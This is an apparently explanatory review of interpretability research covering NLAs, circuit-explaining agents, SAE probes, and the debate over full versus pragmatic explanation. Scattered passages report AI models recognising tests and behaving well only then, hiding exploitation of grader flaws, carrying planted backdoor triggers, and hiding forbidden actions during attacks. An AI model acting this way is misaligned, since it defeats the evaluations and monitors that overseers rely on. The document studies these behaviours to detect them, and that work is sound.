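The description "cities" scores 0.96 and "air travel" scores −0.19. But "capital cities" would also score 0.96, and only a passage about a city that isn't a capital, such as Chicago, would reveal the mistake. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), the OpenAI group acknowledged that a description can score well because it names something that usually occurs alongside the real cause, and then fail on different text.

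OpenAI's 2023 project counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Many later studies, including the tests of Goodfire's agent-written descriptions, used a simpler measure, in which a judge model decides from a feature's description whether a passage activates it. These studies' success rates can't be compared with the 2023 scores, because judging a whole passage is easier than predicting every activation.

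### Models that describe their own features

A model can also learn to describe a feature without seeing example passages. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted a feature's direction into a model's input in place of a token, and trained the model to write the feature's existing label. The features came from SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives scores out of 100 on features the models had not seen in training, and on whole activations, which they had not been trained to describe.

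| Source of the description | Agreement with existing labels | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76 | 45 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70 | 41 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 64 | 40 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained after aligning activations | 74 | 45 | 34 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 34 | 39 |
| Existing labels | 100 | 43 | – |

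Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B described them. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself more accurately than another model can. But part of the advantage arises because different models represent the same information in different coordinates. Llama-3.1-70B nearly matched Llama-3.1-8B on features, though not on whole activations, after the group trained a conversion between their coordinates. The older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so the explainer seems to need only to be closely related to the model it explains.

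The group also trained models to predict the results of activation patching and of deleting words from a prompt, and again found an advantage for models explaining themselves. A good predictor could help researchers choose which experiments to run, but they would still have to run an experiment to check the prediction.

### An agent that learns to search

ACDC and attribution patching start from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trained one agent to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent is a small neural network that chooses which connections to cut, and it learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results.

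The search begins with the 3,000 connections, out of about 32,000, that integrated gradients rank highest. At each step the agent cuts up to 30 connections, cuts all those leaving one component, or stops. Values from a corrupted prompt replace whatever the cut connections carried. The reward is the change in

Φ = w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of connections left, f is the circuit's faithfulness, and τ is the target for f. Because the weight λ is much larger than w, cutting a connection brings a small reward if faithfulness stays above the target and a large penalty if it falls below.

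Khadka trained the agent on twelve tasks, four versions each of picking the right name, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation. The agent then searched for circuits for seven new behaviours without further training. Khadka checked the results in three ways:

- **Necessity:** ablating the circuit from the whole model should destroy the behaviour. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04.
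- **Specificity:** a random circuit of the same size should fail. Random circuits scored about 0.
- **Recovery:** the circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers had identified. Six of the behaviours had such a list. The agent found every component for four of them, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement, and 7 of 8 for acronyms.

The last two checks are fairly easy to pass, because hardly any random circuit would work, and a circuit with several hundred connections can include many of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks by chance. A harder test is to compare each circuit with one made from the same number of top-ranked connections. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful as these on nine of ten behaviours, so the agent had learned something beyond the ranking it started from.

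ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of the ten. For choosing "he" or "she", it needed 67 connections, while the agent needed 390 even after extra training on that behaviour. The agent uses about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 small per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC. However, its original training took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training adds about 40,000. Khadka also excluded induction, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate connections, too many for the agent. MechRL shows that a search procedure can carry over to new behaviours, but it does not yet save work, and people still have to interpret the circuits it finds.

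### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* gives a language-model agent the kind of circuit such searches produce and has it explain what each component does. The test covers 163 components in 84 small transformers whose circuits come from known programs. One of these transformers is the network that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". A good explanation would be that an MLP block detects each "x" and an attention head averages the results.

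The agent observes a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test that hypothesis by intervening on the network. If the test fails, the agent can try another hypothesis, up to three per component. The agent ran with each of four language models in turn.

| Model running the agent | Right type of role | Right description of the task | Code that ran | Soundness of test plans, from 0 to 2 |
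|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The first three models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the claim. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer coding errors.

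An agent can reach the right answer without testing it. On 31 of the tasks, the researchers also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without the fixed procedure. It described the task correctly just as often, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

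The agents also had to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B, a larger, ordinarily trained model, uses or appears to use to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for one that caused it.

Published circuits make a less reliable test, because the agent may have memorised the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared explanations from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 with six published analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. However, when asked about GPT-2 small's name circuit, Claude could list individual heads and their roles from memory. The agent had given no sign of recognising the circuit during its analysis.

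The agent also did no better overall than a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, even though the agent made about 14 tool calls per component. Some disagreements with the published analyses may not have been errors by the agent. For example, one head that researchers had described as attending to the previous token attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of ordinary text samples.

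Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing scrambled numbers into its experimental results. Its accuracy on the name circuit fell sharply once more than about 70% of each result was noise, so it was at least partly using the evidence. Lower noise levels had little effect, but the agent may have either remembered the answer or still been able to detect the pattern.

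They also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A grouping of heads scores higher when exchanges within groups change the output less than exchanges between groups. For the name circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The test checks whether heads belong in the same group, but it doesn't check whether the group is described correctly.

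### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the score is

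1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Training adjusts both copies to raise this score, using reinforcement learning for the verbalizer with reconstruction quality as the reward.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the group had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses. This alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to 0.6 to 0.8 for NLAs on three Claude models, while a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its original writing style.

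The score doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the verbalizer could develop a code that only the reconstructor can use. To check for this, the group paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. The explanations also improved on five tests with known answers, though sometimes not by much. On one, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%.

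### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, the NLA's text described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model replied in Russian. This suggested a problem in the training data, and the team later found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

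In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that an "ends in 91" feature was active before the model used the tool.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. They ran the NLA on 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any explanation referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding conversations. On 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested. When the auditors made the prompts more realistic, the figures stayed the same or fell. Šekrst and Geld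 object that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

### Invented detail

An NLA's text can include false claims. For a passage about Korean history, the text named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

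Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this, because reconstruction rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one text might be "Texas, which the model will use to find the capital", and another "Texas, which the model will use to discuss oil". If the word "Texas" is enough to reconstruct the activation, both texts score the same. Replacing the Texas features with California ones, as Lindsey and colleagues did, distinguishes the two texts, because only the first implies that the model will then answer "Sacramento".

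NLAs do allow a similar experiment. When Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half of the new endings rhymed on "mouse" or "house". In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation made the model more likely to follow an instruction it had been ignoring. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show the activation affects the output, but they point out that the evidence comes from the intervention and not from the reconstruction score, which would be just as high for a false description that happened to identify the same activation.

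NLAs describe a model's states much better than they explain its mechanisms. Each one reads a single layer at a single token. It may indicate that the model represents Texas, but it doesn't show which attention heads carried "Dallas" to that token or how later layers get from Texas to Austin. Researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to which phrase in the description. Attribution graphs have gaps, but researchers can test each connection in them separately.

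In return, NLAs are far easier to read than graphs and can lead researchers to ideas they hadn't thought to look for. But they take a lot of compute to run. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of text, so it is impractical to use them on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training examples come from cases where researchers already know the answer, often because they put the information in the prompt. An oracle is convenient for testing a specific suspicion, but it has to generalise from a narrow set of examples to questions whose answers nobody knows.

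Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles for Opus 4.6. Slightly rewording a question could change the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked about a case where the model had deliberately given a poor answer about electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The group found such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can infer a plausible answer from the question. For example, an oracle asked whether the user is Russian may simply guess yes, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian has had no such hint.

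Starting from a trained NLA produced better oracles than starting from Opus 4.6 itself. But a simpler preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the text leading up to an activation, was often as good.

### Text that can be checked with one run

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write *examples* instead of descriptions. Their MAEM (maximally-activating example metamodel) is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that receives a direction v and writes a passage x meant to activate it. The original model reads the passage, and the score is

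s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, h) at any token of x

Here h is the original model's activation at that token, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions match exactly. Anyone with the original model can check the score by running the model once on the passage, without a judge or a reconstructor.

One experiment used a passage about a woman who stops receiving letters after a telegram and keeps a ration book in a drawer. The passage never mentions war. Given the activation at its final full stop, the MAEM wrote about a woman who "didn't speak of the war". The table compares this text with an NLA's output and with the best matches from 10 million tokens of existing text.

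| Test | MAEM | NLA | Existing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a steering vector's concept from ten options | 96% | 93% | 61% |
| Naming the unstated theme of a passage | 28% | 48% | 9% |
| Naming an unstated step in a factual question | 50% | 82% | 32% |

The MAEM's texts were much shorter than the NLA's, which may partly explain why they mentioned fewer themes. The MAEM's main advantage is that part of its output can be verified exactly. But a passage that activates a direction shows only one thing the direction responds to. When a language model wrote feature descriptions from the MAEM's passages, the descriptions matched 38% of the other texts that activated each feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text. Eight attempts were usually enough to activate a feature, but 6.5% of features weren't activated even after 64. Failures were more common for features that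 depend on position, such as those for lists and tables, than for topic features. Checking that a passage activates a direction also doesn't show how later layers use that direction.

### Trusting an AI to explain an AI

When AI systems write the explanations, run the tests and grade the results, a mistake can pass through every stage. The study of circuit-explaining agents recommends accepting an explanation only after a successful intervention, and leaving failed experiments visible for people to review. It also had two different models grade each description, kept the lower score, and compared a sample of these scores with human ratings. Haklay and colleagues recommend checking whether a model has already learned the published answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLAs as a source of hypotheses and confirm important findings with another method.

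Šekrst and Geld point out that explanations are easiest to confirm in the cases where confirmation matters least. Researchers can test a claim about a rhyme by changing the rhyme, but to check a claim about a hidden goal in a released model, they would need an independent record of that goal, which nobody has. They argue that an explanation should count as evidence only if something observable would go wrong if the explanation were false.

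The closest available test is to train a model to hide something and see whether the tools can reveal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how AI systems grade answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent with an NLA could find the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The result depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned the model's odd habits but not their common cause.

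De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 backdoors, small changes that make a model produce certain words after a secret trigger. Given the direction that detects the trigger, the MAEM named the trigger in 69% of samples when it was an ordinary word such as "Norway", but never when it was a three-digit code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar worry about NLAs, because a model may respond to a trigger it can't put into words.

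## Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

Tools that turn activations into text can help an auditor without explaining how a model works, and several teams have chosen to focus on such tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in December 2025 that they no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, and interpretability researchers at Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Leo Gao of OpenAI still argues for full explanations. Much of the disagreement is over how to interpret a series of practical tests in which simple methods matched or outperformed detailed ones.

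### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful requests. They compared two kinds of classifier on a layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with a few SAE features. The group expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

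They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. They made other prompts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training prompts.

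The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. An SAE probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The group also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, and it did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations. The SAE had probably lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent, so using only twenty features may not be the only problem.

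The SAE features were useful for checking the data. The group used them to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and then removed those differences. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. The group measured the gain from adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then evaluated it on separate test data.

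They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose the best standard method gets 0.91 on both the validation and test sets, while an SAE probe gets 0.92 in validation and 0.89 in the test. The procedure picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score, which lowers the test AUC by 0.02. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

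The group then tried conditions in which they thought SAEs might do better. They used as few as two training examples, made positive examples very rare or very common, flipped up to half of the labels, or changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them. SAE probes had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

Readable features did make some probes easier to repair. One SAE probe for detecting the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment. When the group kept only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, the AUC on the changed prompts rose by 0.024.

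*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results favouring SAEs misled the researchers several times, until they looked harder for a good alternative.

These results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that someone has already labelled. A probe learns directly from the labels, while an SAE learns its features without them. Both studies also used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and SAEs from 2024, so they provide little evidence about other ways of explaining a network.

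### Looking for an unknown problem

These results fit Nanda's view in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He considers SAEs good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but thinks probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Anthropic tested the first situation in 2025 with an auditing game. One team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included SAEs, adversarial prompts and analysis of the training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the game in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) as practical experience in using interpretability to diagnose faults.

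SAEs let the auditors find relevant concepts without knowing what to search for. But semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and needs no access to a model's activations, was also a good baseline in the game. SAEs can therefore help with an audit, but the game is weak evidence that they are necessary.

Anthropic met a real problem of this kind while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), recounts what happened. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to weaken this recognition:

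1. Record the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a matching prompt about talking to a real user.
2. Subtract the second set from the first to get a direction.
3. Subtract this direction from the model's activations while it takes the tests.

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best version of the method used a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

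The 8% is an imprecise estimate of how often the model misbehaves outside tests. Steering removed only part of the model's recognition that it was being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because altering activations may itself cause misbehaviour. Researchers could check for this effect by subtracting random directions of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

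Even so, the study showed that the 0% was misleading without anyone first finding the circuit that recognises tests. But without having found it, researchers don't know what the model uses to recognise a test, or whether the same direction will work on the model's successor.

### Starting with a practical problem

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind uses the Sonnet study as an example for its own work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", which they can measure on a current model and which would show progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

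Part of the team's motivation is disappointment with its own earlier work. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations with few features. The scores went up, but the team could not tell how a given amount of reconstruction error would affect any use of an SAE. It learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks.

The team also thinks that current models offer better problems to study. These models sometimes recognise tests or exploit flaws in how their work is graded, which earlier models seldom did. Researchers can also train a known fault into a model and check whether a method finds it. The team thinks complete reverse engineering is still far off, because SAEs leave large errors, components compensate for one another, and agents produce long sequences of actions.

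The approach still allows research driven by curiosity. The team suggests exploring a promising setting for about two weeks, then looking for a task that would test whether the insight is real. It wants research to be useful within about ten years, and especially in the next two to five, because very capable AI might arrive by then. Someone who expects such AI to take much longer has less reason to accept the team's priorities.

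### The case for full understanding

Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of complete explanation by comparing interpretability to debugging. A programmer can find a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each experiment gives little information, and the programmer's overall picture may be wrong. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would similarly help when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be scheming.

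He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working. In the Sonnet case, a mechanistic account might show that the model recognises tests by several routes and that steering blocks only one of them. Researchers could then look for the others before they caused problems.

Gao argues that researchers can measure progress toward full understanding. They can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much performance remains. He writes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He wants the field to give more credit for passing harder tests, since a more rigorous paper may otherwise look no more impressive than an earlier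 one.

Gao's plan starts with small networks. If researchers could build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, they might find patterns that make GPT-2 easier to explain. Weight-sparse transformers could help with this even if they never match the best models. The plan depends on small and large networks having enough in common, and he accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

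### Anthropic's change of priorities

In his essay, Amodei compared the long-term aim of interpretability to an MRI scan that would reveal many kinds of fault in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He was willing to bet that the field would reach this aim within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the nearer goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, he called for more researchers and for policies that would give them more time, such as controls on chip exports.

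In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining networks. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of detail.

One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators need to find out why the model acted as it did.

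Both are reasons to look inside models, but neither requires a complete explanation. A monitor has to detect signs of trouble quickly, and an investigator has to explain one event. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools of this kind on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence, which leaves them some way short of Amodei's goal for 2027.

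### Can a complex network have a short explanation?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach altogether. A common objection is that faithful explanations must grow as systems become more complex, until they are too long to be useful. Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems.

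Access to every activation makes explanations easier to test, but not shorter. How short they can be depends on how much regularity the network contains. A few formulas describe most of what the modular addition network does, but an explanation of a model that has memorised a million unrelated facts has to list them in some form, because no formula will produce them.

A long explanation could still be useful if people could look up the part they needed, as in an encyclopedia. A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that this would work. To be certain of even one answer, someone would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides the mechanism it describes. For example, researchers might find the circuit that makes a model refuse requests for malware but miss a separate mechanism that switches the refusal off when a request is in an unusual format.

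This is a good objection to claims of certainty, but a weaker one to explanations that are merely well supported. Biologists' explanations of the heart are useful even though nobody has a complete explanation of the body. The commenter accepts that well-supported explanations could be more robust than simpler methods, but has become less hopeful about them because components compensate for one another, which makes the explanations hard to establish in practice.

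### How much must an explanation cover?

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue written when GPT-4 was the leading model, one participant argued that an explanation of a large model must account for about 99% of its performance. By a rough calculation, an explanation that accounted for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5, so it could omit whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5. This reasoning resembles Greenblatt's objection to percentages of recovered loss.

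Another participant doubted that the threshold was so high. The differences that matter for safety might be concentrated in a few places that a partial explanation could cover. The ablations used to measure the missing performance might also cause some of it. The first participant replied that the percentage alone doesn't show which parts the explanation covers.

The two participants discussed an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words already in the text. Researchers could explain 77% of its effect on ordinary text, but only 30% to 40% with a more specific account of how it works. One participant considered this among the best explanations of a component, while the other considered it far from complete.

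How complete an explanation needs to be depends on the claim it supports. A partial explanation can establish that a model has a particular fault, but showing that it has no serious faults requires a much more complete one. Even the participant who defended the field was pessimistic about ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features, which would need something like 99.9% coverage. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 99.9% coverage could still leave a million of them unexamined.

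### Do practical tests favour shallow methods?

If researchers choose projects by their current performance on tasks, they may abandon a method before it has had time to develop. Potts notes that many AI researchers once considered neural networks a dead end. Another commenter on Gao's essay would judge an approach by where it might lead after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

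Practical tests can also be misleading. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on a test where every lying model wrote this, but it would miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

However, practical tests can still require understanding the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts the auditing game as a proxy task, because auditors had to understand something about the model to find its hidden objective. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. If detailed explanations are as valuable as Gao expects, they should eventually outperform other methods on tasks like these.

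Some patience is reasonable, but researchers could defend almost any method indefinitely by promising that it will be useful later. A participant in the older dialogue suggested supporting mechanistic work for a time even if it performs worse than simpler methods, while still comparing it with them.

The tests so far also don't show that interpretability is useless for safety. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he had no success story. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, OpenAI found and fixed the problem without any publicly known help from mechanistic analysis. The Sonnet 4.5 study and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders have since come closer to a success story. But both relied on partial readings of a model's activations, so they support interpretability in general more than the search for complete explanations.

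### Would automation make it affordable?

Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At two hours each, a million circuits would take one person about 1,000 working years. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed could finish in one working year. If agents could do the work reliably, the amount of labor would no longer be a good reason to give up on complete explanations. There would be even less work to do if Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable.

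Checking the results is the difficult part. Agents can produce explanations quickly, but they often test them poorly, and the wrong circuit can get a better faithfulness score than the right one. If agents tried to maximise such a score, they would probably find many explanations that exploit its flaws. Gao's call for stricter tests therefore becomes more important as explanations become easier to produce.

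Automation also changes what it would mean to understand a model. People could not read a million explanations, so they would have to ask an AI system to find and summarise the relevant ones. The first commenter on Gao's essay does not count this as "full human understanding", which would require a person to answer questions without handing them to another system. A reliable system might be enough for someone who wants to find faults, but someone who is worried that AI systems will deceive people would have the same worry about the system giving the explanations.

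### What the sides have in common

Neither side claims that researchers understand large models well today. The DeepMind team can't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering will succeed and doesn't want everyone to stop. It calls this work "one bet among several" and argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. It still uses SAEs to look for unexpected causes of a model's behaviour. Gao, like Nanda, thinks open-ended exploration needs good empirical feedback. The commenter who called full human understanding unattainable also wants most of the ambitious research to continue, because it may lead to new tools and apply to future systems.

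Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would for now rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects this kind of testing to start failing as the stakes rise.

The choice is partly about how to use a small number of researchers. *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking networks apart in this way. The field is so small that moving even one large team towards monitoring noticeably reduces the work on complete explanations, even if everyone agrees that some of that work should continue.
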